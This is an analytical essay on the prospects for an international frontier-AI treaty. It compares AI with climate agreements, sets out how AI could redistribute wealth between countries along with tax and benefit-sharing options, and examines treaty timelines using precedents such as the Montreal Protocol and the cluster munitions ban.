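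The article treats President Trump's two withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement as a sign that he is less likely to join AI treaties. But he may have withdrawn because he distrusts multilateral agreements in general, in which case settling the climate dispute would not make him more willing to sign an AI treaty. His first term is also a counterexample to the strict claim, because his government took the United States out of the Paris Agreement but joined the Global Partnership on AI, possibly to limit Chinese influence. That partnership is a forum without binding rules, and limits on frontier AI would require much more of states, so it shows only that they can cooperate on AI to some extent while they disagree about the climate.

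Climate talks could still harm AI talks by giving governments reason to distrust promises of money. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, donors pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change. The fund's target for 2026–2029 is at least $1.2 billion, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). A government that has waited for climate finance may reasonably doubt an offer of AI funds in return for accepting safety rules. Paying some of the money in advance would remedy this and is far easier than solving climate change first.

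### The convention, Kyoto and Paris

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that every country eventually signed it. The convention aimed to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. It required countries to report their emissions but set no binding limits on them. Its members meet at a yearly Conference of the Parties, or COP. They have never agreed on rules for voting on substantive matters, so they decide by consensus.

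The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding limits, but only for industrialised countries. Together, these countries were to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus a further 30% in the next period. It could escape this penalty by leaving, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, and China had no limit to meet. Harvard International Review suggests that the strict, jointly negotiated targets discouraged some large polluters from taking part.

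The Paris Agreement of 2015, which more than 190 countries joined, lets each country choose its own target. Countries must submit targets and strengthen them over time, but they are not legally required to meet them. The agreement relies on political pressure, which is weak because a government that criticises another's failure may draw attention to its own, and because a government can avoid embarrassment by promising little.

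Neither Kyoto nor Paris removed the reason to free-ride. In the earlier example of ten countries, each lost $0.7 billion by contributing, whatever the others did. Kyoto was meant to make countries contribute anyway, but some stayed out or left. Paris kept nearly everyone in by letting each country decide how much to contribute.

The results are poor but not negligible. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown about half as fast since, although the slowdown alone doesn't show how much the Paris Agreement contributed. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. As Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports, UNEP expects warming of up to 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries fulfil their pledges, and 2.1°C if they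 also meet their net-zero targets. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. UNEP now considers exceeding 1.5°C unavoidable, and in its best scenario warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century.

Leaving these agreements is easy. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in February 2021, after Trump's first withdrawal, and left again on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. A month later it gave notice that it would also leave the 1992 convention. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, one year after the notice, under the treaty terms set out in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention.

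COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, was the longest conference in the history of the climate talks and ended without its main agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) adds that opponents feared the pact's references to carbon capture could justify continued fossil fuel production. Accounts of the last hours differ. In Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the conference presidency said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels, and that the EU then objected over trade provisions. The EU said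 it could not support a text that failed to acknowledge the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments.

Whichever account is right, under the consensus rule, countries that wanted a stronger text could block the pact as easily as those that wanted a weaker one. Delegates still adopted 46 narrower decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*, though Carbon Brief describes several of the outcomes as limited or procedural. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries did not need anyone else's consent to set a joint target of meeting 35% of final energy consumption with electricity by 2035.

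### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed penalizing countries that free-ride on others' emissions cuts. A group of countries would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a tonne, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his economic model of the world's main regions, the only stable coalitions without penalties cut emissions very little. Small tariffs could hold together a large coalition that cut emissions substantially. The tariffs worked less well when the club required a very high carbon price, because countries then saved more by staying out.

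In the ten-country example, suppose each member of the club imposes trade costs of $0.1 billion on each outsider. If eight countries are members, an outsider loses $0.8 billion in trade and saves $0.7 billion by not contributing, so it joins. If six are members, an outsider loses $0.6 billion and stays out. The six members would also do better by leaving, so the club dissolves. A club therefore needs enough large economies at the start. Unlike most sanctions, a modest tariff can benefit the countries that impose it, so they have less reason to stop.

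Governments have never tried the full scheme for the climate. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members only in ozone-depleting substances and related products. The EU's carbon border charge covers the emissions from making certain imports, such as steel and cement, so it puts much less pressure on a country than a tariff on all its exports would.

An AI club could make its members' markets, advanced chips or cloud computing available only to countries that enforce certain safety rules. This could work well against countries that attract developers by having laxer rules than their neighbours, which is the AI problem that most resembles carbon emissions. Such a country gains some investment but could lose much more if the club shut its companies out. Members could also deny it chips altogether, which would hurt more than a tariff, at least until it found another supplier.

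A club would have much more trouble stopping a race between the leading powers. In the two-state game from the previous section, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state expects a payoff of 3.6 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. A penalty would have to reduce its payoff from racing by more than 0.6, a fifth of what it gains from restraint. A tariff of a few per cent would cost a large economy far less. The penalty would also have to take effect before the state won the race, because a winner with a permanent lead might be able to ignore it. If the state outside the club were the United States or China, many members would depend on trade with it and might hesitate to impose the penalty.

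### Where the comparison breaks down

Far fewer states would have to agree on frontier AI than on the climate. Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, and the Los Angeles Times reports that 124 of them increased their emissions in 2025. A handful of countries drive frontier AI development, so they could negotiate without a conference of more than 190 parties. But because there are so few, an agreement would need every one of them. The Paris Agreement survived the withdrawal of the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, but an agreement to limit frontier AI probably would not.

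Climate agreements can also help even when they are imperfect. Warming builds up gradually, and five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian. Each country's cuts help even if other countries do nothing, and a government that promised too little can promise more five years later. Where an AI risk depends on the least careful developer, that one developer may be enough to cause the harm, and there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Voluntary pledges like those in the Paris Agreement are therefore a worse model for these AI risks than for climate change.

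Breaches of an AI agreement are also harder to detect. Statisticians can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns, and UNEP could identify the American increase within a year. The IEA already uses satellites to track AI data centres, but satellite images don't show whether the computers inside are training a prohibited model or running a permitted one. Verifying that would require access to the chips, records or staff.

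The largest difference between cooperation on AI and on climate may be what a state or company gains by defecting. A country that ignores its climate pledge mainly saves money, and it saves less as clean energy becomes cheaper. With AI, the rewards for defecting include military power and may grow as the systems become more capable. The commercial stakes are already high, with five technology companies now investing more each year than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Harvard International Review suggests that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate.

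One difference from climate change favours cooperation on AI. A state that loses control of an AI system could be among the first victims, whereas a country that burns more coal bears only a small part of the damage. If states fear losing control, mutual restraint could therefore be stable, as in the two-state game. A country can gain by polluting, however, even if it fully accepts climate science.

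## Does AI make it necessary to settle how wealth is shared between countries?

Disputes about wealth could obstruct an agreement on AI more easily than one on emissions, because AI may determine which countries grow rich. A government that expects its country to fall behind has reason to demand something in return for accepting limits on AI, but it may settle for much less than a fair division of the world's wealth.

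### How AI could make some countries poorer

Many developing countries have grown over the past fifty years by exporting natural resources or goods made cheaply with low-wage labour. Korinek and Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could erode both advantages. In their account, an innovation lowers wages if it leads employers to want less labour at the old wage. If machines could sew shirts cheaply in Ohio, buyers would need fewer workers in Dhaka, and wages there would fall. Such machines tend to come from rich countries, where high wages encourage companies to automate. Once a company has paid to develop the technology, it can sell it worldwide at little extra cost, even in countries where many people are looking for work.

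Countries that export natural resources could lose even as the world gets richer. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, world output is

*Y* = *L*^γ × *N*^(1−γ)

where *L* is skilled labour, *N* is natural resources, and resource exporters receive the share 1 − γ of output. Suppose that output is 100 and their share is 20%, so they receive 20. If AI raised output to 110 but reduced their share to 15%, they would receive 16.5. The world would be 10% richer and the exporters 17.5% poorer.

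If the winners and losers from AI lived in one country, its government could tax the winners to compensate the losers, so that everybody gained. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens.

The profits from AI may also go to very few countries. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, told UN News that the frontier developers are basically in the United States and China. A speaker at a UN meeting said, according to the transcript, that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has another 15%.

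A country may even lose income by using AI successfully. An accounting firm in São Paulo that replaces staff with a foreign AI agent can serve more clients per paid hour, but part of what they pay now goes abroad. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models this for a small economy whose trade is balanced. National income is then

*E* = (1 − μ_T) × *Y*_T / (γ_T + γ_N × μ_N)

where *Y*_T is the output of tradable goods, meaning those the country could sell abroad. γ_T and γ_N are the shares of spending that go to tradable goods and to local services, and μ_T and μ_N are the shares of revenue that each sector pays to foreign AI suppliers.

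Suppose people in a country spend 30% of their income on tradable goods, 40% on local services such as accounting, and the rest on work that only humans can do. If the country produces $30 billion of tradable goods and uses no foreign AI agents, its income is 30 / 0.3 = $100 billion. Now suppose local services start to pay 10% of their revenue to foreign suppliers of AI agents, and the output of tradable goods stays the same. Income falls to 30 / 0.34, or about $88 billion, because the $30 billion must now cover both tradable goods and the agents, which together take 34% of income. To get back to $100 billion, the country would have to produce $34 billion of tradable goods, 13% more than before, with the extra $4 billion paying for the agents.

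Consumers may still gain, because agents can make local services cheaper. Whether they do depends on how much of the saving the agent's supplier keeps. Levy Yeyati uses Brazil's national accounts to estimate the break-even price of an agent once wages have fallen as low as workers will accept. His results imply that when a local firm uses an agent for a task that a person does for $100, the country's value added, measured at constant prices, rises only if the agent costs less than about $15. For exporters the limit is about $66, because lower costs let them sell more abroad. These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure what has happened in Brazil. The accounts predate generative AI, and Levy Yeyati had no data on suppliers' costs or bargaining power.

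### How much wider the gap could become

Economists at the International Monetary Fund expect AI to widen the gap between countries without making the poorer ones poorer. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could raise world output by 1.3% to almost 4% over a decade. The United States would gain most, at 1.9% to 5.6%, and AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries.

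In the model, rich countries gain more from AI for three reasons. AI affects more of their work, with up to 60% of jobs highly exposed to it, compared with 26% in low-income countries. They also have better infrastructure, skills and institutions for using AI, and easier access to chips and data. If poorer countries' access became more limited, the United States would gain more than three times as much as low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries would narrow the gap but not close it.

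These projections are less gloomy than Korinek and Stiglitz's partly because Cerutti and colleagues assume that AI makes every economy more productive, though by different amounts, and don't model unemployment explicitly. They describe their results as scenarios rather than definitive forecasts.

Growth of this size would hardly change the existing gap. If AI raised average income by 5% in a country where it is $60,000 and by 2.5% in one where it is $1,000, the ratio between them would rise from 60 to about 61.5. If AI instead caused the kind of acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible, and the rich country grew by 10% a year while the poor one grew by 3%, the ratio would reach about 116 after ten years. As with climate change, the claim that AI would make the problem worse is strong only under extreme forecasts.

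Some economists expect AI to widen inequality within countries, while others think it will narrow inequality by disrupting mainly high-income jobs. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) shows that the two views reflect different ways AI affects the economy. For instance, a lawyer might earn less because of AI, while shareholders of the company that sold it earn more. Governments can deal with much of this on their own, since the lawyer and many of the shareholders may pay tax in the same country.

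### Could cheap AI help poorer countries catch up?

Expertise is scarce in poor countries, and AI could make it cheap. A farmer who has never met an agronomist could get advice suited to the local soil and weather, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect large gains in agriculture from such tools. *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the UN Development Programme, describes several working examples. In Mongolia, lenders who use AI to assess borrowers have made more than $70 million in small loans to nearly 4,000 businesses. Forecasters in northeast India have used AI to double the accuracy of their flood predictions.

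AI has also spread quickly, gaining 1.2 billion users in three years. Nearly 70% of them live in developing countries, but those countries have over 80% of the world's population. In some high-income countries, two in three people use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many low-income ones. Many people in poor countries can't use AI at all because they are among the 2.2 billion people worldwide who are still offline.

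When AI makes expertise cheaper, people who need an expert benefit, but the experts themselves don't always. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), a theoretical paper, explains how the same AI system could have opposite effects in rich and poor countries. In a rich country, it might do routine work and push people towards harder problems. In a poor country, where fewer workers have advanced knowledge, it might take over the harder problems and push people into routine work.

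Aneja and Gupta also question whether wider access to AI is good in itself. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), they criticise the UN for treating a lack of AI mainly as a deficit to overcome, without asking who profits when a risky technology spreads. Levy Yeyati's model gives this objection some support. In it, a country could have many AI users and still lose income, so user numbers can't show whether AI is closing the income gap between countries. UNDP says divergence is not inevitable, but warned in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that gaps could grow without strong policies.

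### What a government can do alone

A country with successful AI companies can tax them and share the proceeds with its citizens without other countries' agreement. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that the owners of capital did nothing to earn many of the gains from automation, so governments can tax those gains without discouraging much useful work. A government could also take shares in companies that build on publicly funded research and hold them in a fund that the whole nation owns.

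Poorer governments have fewer options because many of their people work informally and pay no income tax. If AI replaces workers who do pay it, revenue falls just when more people need support. Digital payments may help because they leave records that tax officials can check. Korinek and Stiglitz also recommend policies that affect what people earn before taxes and benefits, such as building infrastructure, which employs many unskilled workers.

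A government could also tax purchases of foreign AI. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task that a foreign supplier's AI agent can do at a cost to the supplier of $10. If the supplier and the buyer split the $90 saving equally, the buyer pays $55. Under the bargaining rule in Levy Yeyati's model, a 10% tax would reduce what the supplier receives to about $50.45, and the buyer would pay $55.50 including tax. The government would collect about $5.05, with the supplier bearing roughly nine tenths of the tax.

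But other governments can retaliate against a country that taxes their companies. Canada introduced a tax on large digital companies' revenue but abandoned it in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country that taxed American AI would have even less power to resist than Canada.

### A company that can choose where to pay tax

Countries also compete for companies. A car factory is expensive to move, but an AI company can transfer legal ownership of its models to another country without moving its engineers.

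Suppose such a company makes $10 billion a year in profit. Country A taxes profits at 25% and country B at 10%, and shifting the profit to B would cost the company $0.5 billion a year in fees and reorganisation. The company would pay $2.5 billion in tax in A, but only $1.5 billion in tax and costs in B, so it shifts the profit and A collects nothing. To keep the company, A would have to cut its rate to 15%, where the company would pay $1.5 billion either way. B could then cut its rate to win the company back. Each government gains by undercutting the other, although together they would collect more if both kept their rates high.

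Now suppose governments agree on a minimum rate of 15%. If the company moves to B, it pays $1.5 billion in tax and $0.5 billion in costs, so moving saves it only $0.5 billion. A can keep the company by charging 20%, and collect $2 billion rather than $1.5 billion. B can't start another round of cuts, because other countries would collect any tax it gave up.

The minimum does little for a third country, C, where many of the company's customers live. Under the traditional rules, a country can generally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, and an AI company can serve customers in C from a data centre abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore call for global rules that would let countries tax transactions within their borders. They also suggest a minimum tax on capital.

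### The minimum tax and the UN talks

In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax on multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. They reached the agreement through a forum led by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. If a company pays less than 15% in one country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. Dozens of countries have put the tax into law.

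The agreement has a large gap for AI. In January 2025 Trump declared that it had no force in the United States, and a year later the other members agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main cross-border rules, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. Countries can still top up the tax on these groups' local profits. But most leading AI companies are American, so the rules meant to stop them from benefiting from low taxes abroad no longer fully apply to them. A companion plan to give more taxing rights to the countries where customers live has stalled.

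Many developing countries want the UN to set tax rules instead. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 119 to 9, with 43 abstentions, to start negotiating a framework convention on international tax cooperation. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The remaining negotiators are due to finish in 2027. They are also working on a protocol on taxing cross-border services, which could cover AI agents. A treaty without the United States could still help its members coordinate, but it would not oblige the American government to accept their taxes.

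### What the windfall clause would require

Companies could also promise in advance to share their profits. The windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, is a binding commitment by AI developers to give away part of any extremely large profits. The share a company owes rises as its profits grow relative to world output, much like a progressive income tax.

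Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output ($120 billion), 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. A company that made $2 trillion in profit would owe about $171 billion. That is not far below total official aid to developing countries in 2024, but it comes to only about $21 per person worldwide.

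Companies would risk least by signing the clause early, while none expects to owe much and none knows which will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal that the United States and China agree in advance to share the gains relies on the same reasoning. The clause needs no treaty, but the leading developers would have to sign it, somebody would have to decide who receives the money, and courts would have to enforce it against companies that might by then be richer than most states. A company could try to avoid paying by moving its profits to an affiliate that hadn't signed, and a government could tax the profits first. The clause could therefore supplement international taxation, but governments would still need to agree.

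### What governments asked the UN for

None of this shows that states must settle how to divide the world's wealth before they can agree on AI. The 1,532 written submissions to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, are some of the best evidence of what states want. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions that AI requires. Most other groups put safety first.

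This difference matters because governments, rather than charities or academics, sign treaties. Civil society sent more submissions than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta, so the overall demand for safety is weak evidence of what governments would accept. Tammsaar, who co-chaired the dialogue, said developing countries worry that AI is moving so fast they may never catch up.

But a government can make capacity-building a priority without making it a condition of a safety agreement. The questionnaire let respondents choose up to four of seven themes, so a government that ranked capacity-building first may have chosen safety as well. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the dialogue also says the dialogue is not a negotiating forum. A government could ask for help there without saying what it would give in return, or whether it would reject a safety agreement that offered no help.

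Some groups that speak for poorer countries want strict limits on AI. GSA (2026), the Global South Alliance, asked for agreed "red lines" and a common understanding of how to carry out moratoria on systems with unacceptable risks. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) submission begins its explanation of its priorities with safety, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on rapidly growing evidence that AI causes harm. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, instead put the compatibility of different countries' rules first.

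Governments also asked for much less than a settlement of global inequality. The UN Secretary-General announced an AI capacity-building network at the dialogue and pressed for a Global Fund for AI. The United States, which could contribute more computing power than any other country, stayed away.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for offering countries benefits in return for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty's members recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and agreed to share equipment, materials and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 states belong to the treaty.

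The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the world extremely unequal. It let five members keep their nuclear weapons and did nothing about the general division of wealth. In 1974, four years after it entered into force, developing countries persuaded the UN General Assembly to call for a "New International Economic Order" to redistribute economic power. Rich countries never put most of it into practice, but the treaty survived. This is strong evidence against the claim that countries must settle how wealth is shared before they can cooperate on a dangerous technology.

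The weaker claim that some countries would have to be compensated for joining an AI agreement is much more plausible. Suppose that joining would cost a country $3 billion a year in lost growth and give it extra safety worth $2 billion a year. It would refuse to join without compensation, but it should accept if other members offered it benefits worth more than $1 billion a year. The country doesn't need to be as rich as the other members, but it must believe that they will provide the benefits. Vague promises can cause lasting resentment. Many states without nuclear weapons, for example, complain that export controls keep technology from them and that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Disputes over benefits can also delay an agreement, as when negotiators of the 2025 Pandemic Agreement postponed the rules on sharing vaccines and pathogen samples.

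Poorer countries have less bargaining power over AI than some states had over nuclear weapons in 1968. Sweden, for example, had seriously explored building a bomb, so its restraint was valuable to others. Most countries can't build a frontier model, and the United States and China could limit their largest training runs without anyone else's consent. Other countries' cooperation would matter more if developers tried to move to places with lax rules, or if dangerous systems became cheap enough for many more countries to build. Those countries may therefore be able to demand more in return for restraint as AI spreads, which is a reason to negotiate early.

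Sharing the benefits can also spread the danger. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Handing over the weights of an AI model that can help design weapons would be a similar mistake, because nobody could take them back. Giving countries access to models that run on the developer's servers would be safer. But the developer could then cut them off or raise the price, and Levy Yeyati shows that suppliers could charge more at renewal once a country had lost the skills to do the work itself. A government that accepted such access in exchange for restraint would therefore have good reason to demand long-term guarantees of supply and price.

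## How long do international agreements take, and do crises shorten the wait?

Governments often take longer to start negotiating a treaty than to finish it. Once talks begin, governments typically need a few years to agree on a text and another year or more to bring it into force. A crisis can cut the process to months, but mainly when the agreement requires little of the parties and somebody has already drafted most of it.

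### Four stages

A treaty usually begins with governments recognising a problem and later opening formal talks on it. Negotiators settle the wording and then adopt the text. States then ratify the treaty, formally committing themselves to it, generally after their parliaments have approved it. Once enough states have ratified it, the treaty enters into force and binds those states.

The table gives dates for ten cases. The last three columns show the waits in years, counted from the months given. A plus sign means the wait was still going on in November 2026.

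| Agreement | Problem recognised | Talks opened | Text adopted | In force | Wait for talks | Talks | Wait for entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Mar 1954 (fallout from a US test) | Oct 1958 | Jul 1963 | Oct 1963 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958 (Irish proposal at the UN) | Aug 1965 | Jun 1968 | Mar 1970 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Nuclear accident notification convention | Apr 1986 (Chernobyl) | Jul 1986 | Sep 1986 | Oct 1986 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
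| Montreal Protocol | Jun 1974 (research on ozone loss) | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Jun 1925 (Geneva Protocol) | Mar 1980 | Sep 1992 | Apr 1997 | 54.8 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Mar 1954 (fallout from a US test) | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | No | 39.8 | 2.7 | 30.2+ |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 1974 (first proposals for a ban) | Feb 2007 | May 2008 | Aug 2010 | about 33 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
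| High Seas Treaty | Nov 2004 (UN working group) | Dec 2017 | Jun 2023 | Jan 2026 | 13.1 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Jan 2020 (COVID-19 emergency) | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | No | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.5+ |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Apr 2013 (UN expert's call for a moratorium) | May 2014 | No | No | 1.1 | 12.5+ | – |

The first date in each row is a matter of judgement. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of poison gas but let states keep stockpiles, so one could argue that governments recognised the problem of stockpiles much later. The start of talks can also be debatable. The Montreal Protocol took 5.7 years rather than nine months if we count from January 1982, when governments began negotiating about the ozone layer.

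Even so, the longest wait usually comes before talks open. In these ten cases, the median wait before talks was nearly ten years, compared with 2.8 years for the talks that produced a text and 1.8 years for entry into force among the treaties that reached it.

The High Seas Treaty, which allows states to create protected areas in international waters, followed this pattern. Diplomats spent 13 years in preparatory bodies before the UN General Assembly convened a negotiating conference. According to the United Nations, the conference held five substantive sessions between 2018 and 2023. The treaty would take effect 120 days after any 60 ratifications, and High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker* dates the sixtieth to 19 September 2025. A year later the treaty had 100 parties.

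The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, is not in force because its negotiators required 44 named states to ratify it first. It has 179 parties, according to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but nine of the 44 are missing. The United States and China signed without ratifying, India never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A treaty can influence states before it is in force, and countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection under this treaty until all nine ratify. The negotiators of an AI treaty would also have to decide which states must ratify it. If they required the United States and China to ratify, either could block the treaty alone. If they didn't, it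 might enter into force without the states that matter most.

### What larger samples add

Ten selected cases cannot show how long agreements usually take. Mazzega's *Environmental ratification moves* covers 51 environmental treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018, using dates mostly from UN records. The 49 with a measurable delay entered into force an average of 4.7 years after adoption, with a median of 4.4 years. One treaty took more than 17 years. Half of all signatures came within 35 days, but the median ratification came 5.1 years after adoption. The median ratification took 328 days for the Paris climate agreement but more than 13 years for a convention on shared rivers.

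Treaties on other subjects may be somewhat faster. An undated table by KEI, an organisation that works on intellectual property, covers 50 treaties. Those on intellectual property took an average of 4.1 years to enter into force. The others took an average of 2.9 years, with a median of 1.8, after correcting the landmine treaty's entry into force from 2009 to 1999. Without that correction, their average is 3.4 years.

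These figures are too optimistic as a guide to new talks, because lists of treaties leave out the talks that failed. Suppose governments open ten sets of talks, and six produce a treaty after three years while four never do. A list of treaties would show an average of three years, but a government opening new talks would have only a 60% chance of getting a treaty at all. The Arms Control Association's index includes proposed treaties as well as finished ones, such as a proposed ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. Governments agreed on a mandate to negotiate the ban in 1995 and still have no text.

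The same bias affects studies of how treaties come about. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties, but he chose the treaties partly for their many ratifications and high compliance. He found that most had been in preparation for years or decades and governments completed them when the political situation became favourable. In his view, trust between the parties helps but isn't essential, because states join such treaties out of self-interest.

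Favourable conditions for agreement are much more common in some periods than in others. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, after the Cold War, and none in the 2000s. An average over several decades may therefore be a poor guide to what governments could achieve in a period of rivalry.

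### Why the Montreal Protocol was fast

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments negotiated the protocol itself in nine months, partly because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1986, DuPont said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A limit would reduce its CFC sales, but it could sell the substitutes instead.

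The protocol also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, so a country that produced CFCs and refused to join would lose customers. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no government had to worry that it would bear the cost while the main consumers carried on as before.

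Unusually, members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying anything again. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide under certain conditions. The new limit binds every member about six months later. In 1990 members used this procedure to turn a planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. Because AI changes so fast, a procedure like this could matter more than how quickly governments agree on the first treaty.

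Governments had also divided the work into two steps. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol added those limits two and a half years later. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) consider the same design for AI, in which states first agree on a general framework convention and later add specific rules. This lets governments start before they agree on limits, but it does not ensure that the second step succeeds, as the Kyoto Protocol showed for the climate.

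Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers, and access to advanced chips could take the place of the trade penalty. But a state that gave up a more capable AI system would have nothing equivalent to use instead, whereas DuPont could stop making CFCs and still sell other refrigerants.

### A deadline and a vote

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and kill civilians later. States first tried to deal with them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, as members of the climate convention do. In 2007, a group of states frustrated by vetoes began separate talks, known as the Oslo Process.

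Wan and colleagues point to four ways the talks on cluster munitions differed from the CCW. The participants committed to a shared goal before they began, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included civil society groups. They adopted a ban after 15 months. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them, and Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions.

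The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human approval, have stayed in the CCW. In 2021, members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, with Russia, the United States and others opposed. By November 2026, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), government experts had reached consensus on the elements of possible rules, but not on whether they would be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations.

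This majority was not enough under the consensus rule. The CCW's review conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement because the members had at last agreed to develop an instrument. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude a binding one by the end of 2026 (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

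Wan and colleagues recommend an Oslo-style process for autonomous weapons. They acknowledge that the resulting treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but expect its standards to spread and to damage the reputation of states that ignore them. But diplomats in Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) warned that a ban would be of little use if the countries developing these weapons stayed out. This objection is stronger for frontier AI than for cluster munitions. Each state that gives up cluster munitions makes some civilians safer, but a frontier AI treaty without the leading developers would do little to stop a race between them.

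Voting prevents one state from blocking a text, but it can't make that state ratify. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts how talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, held in a conference that required consensus, ended without it in August 1996. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote a month later. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 specific states ratify it, so any one of them can still block it.

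### After Cuba and Chernobyl

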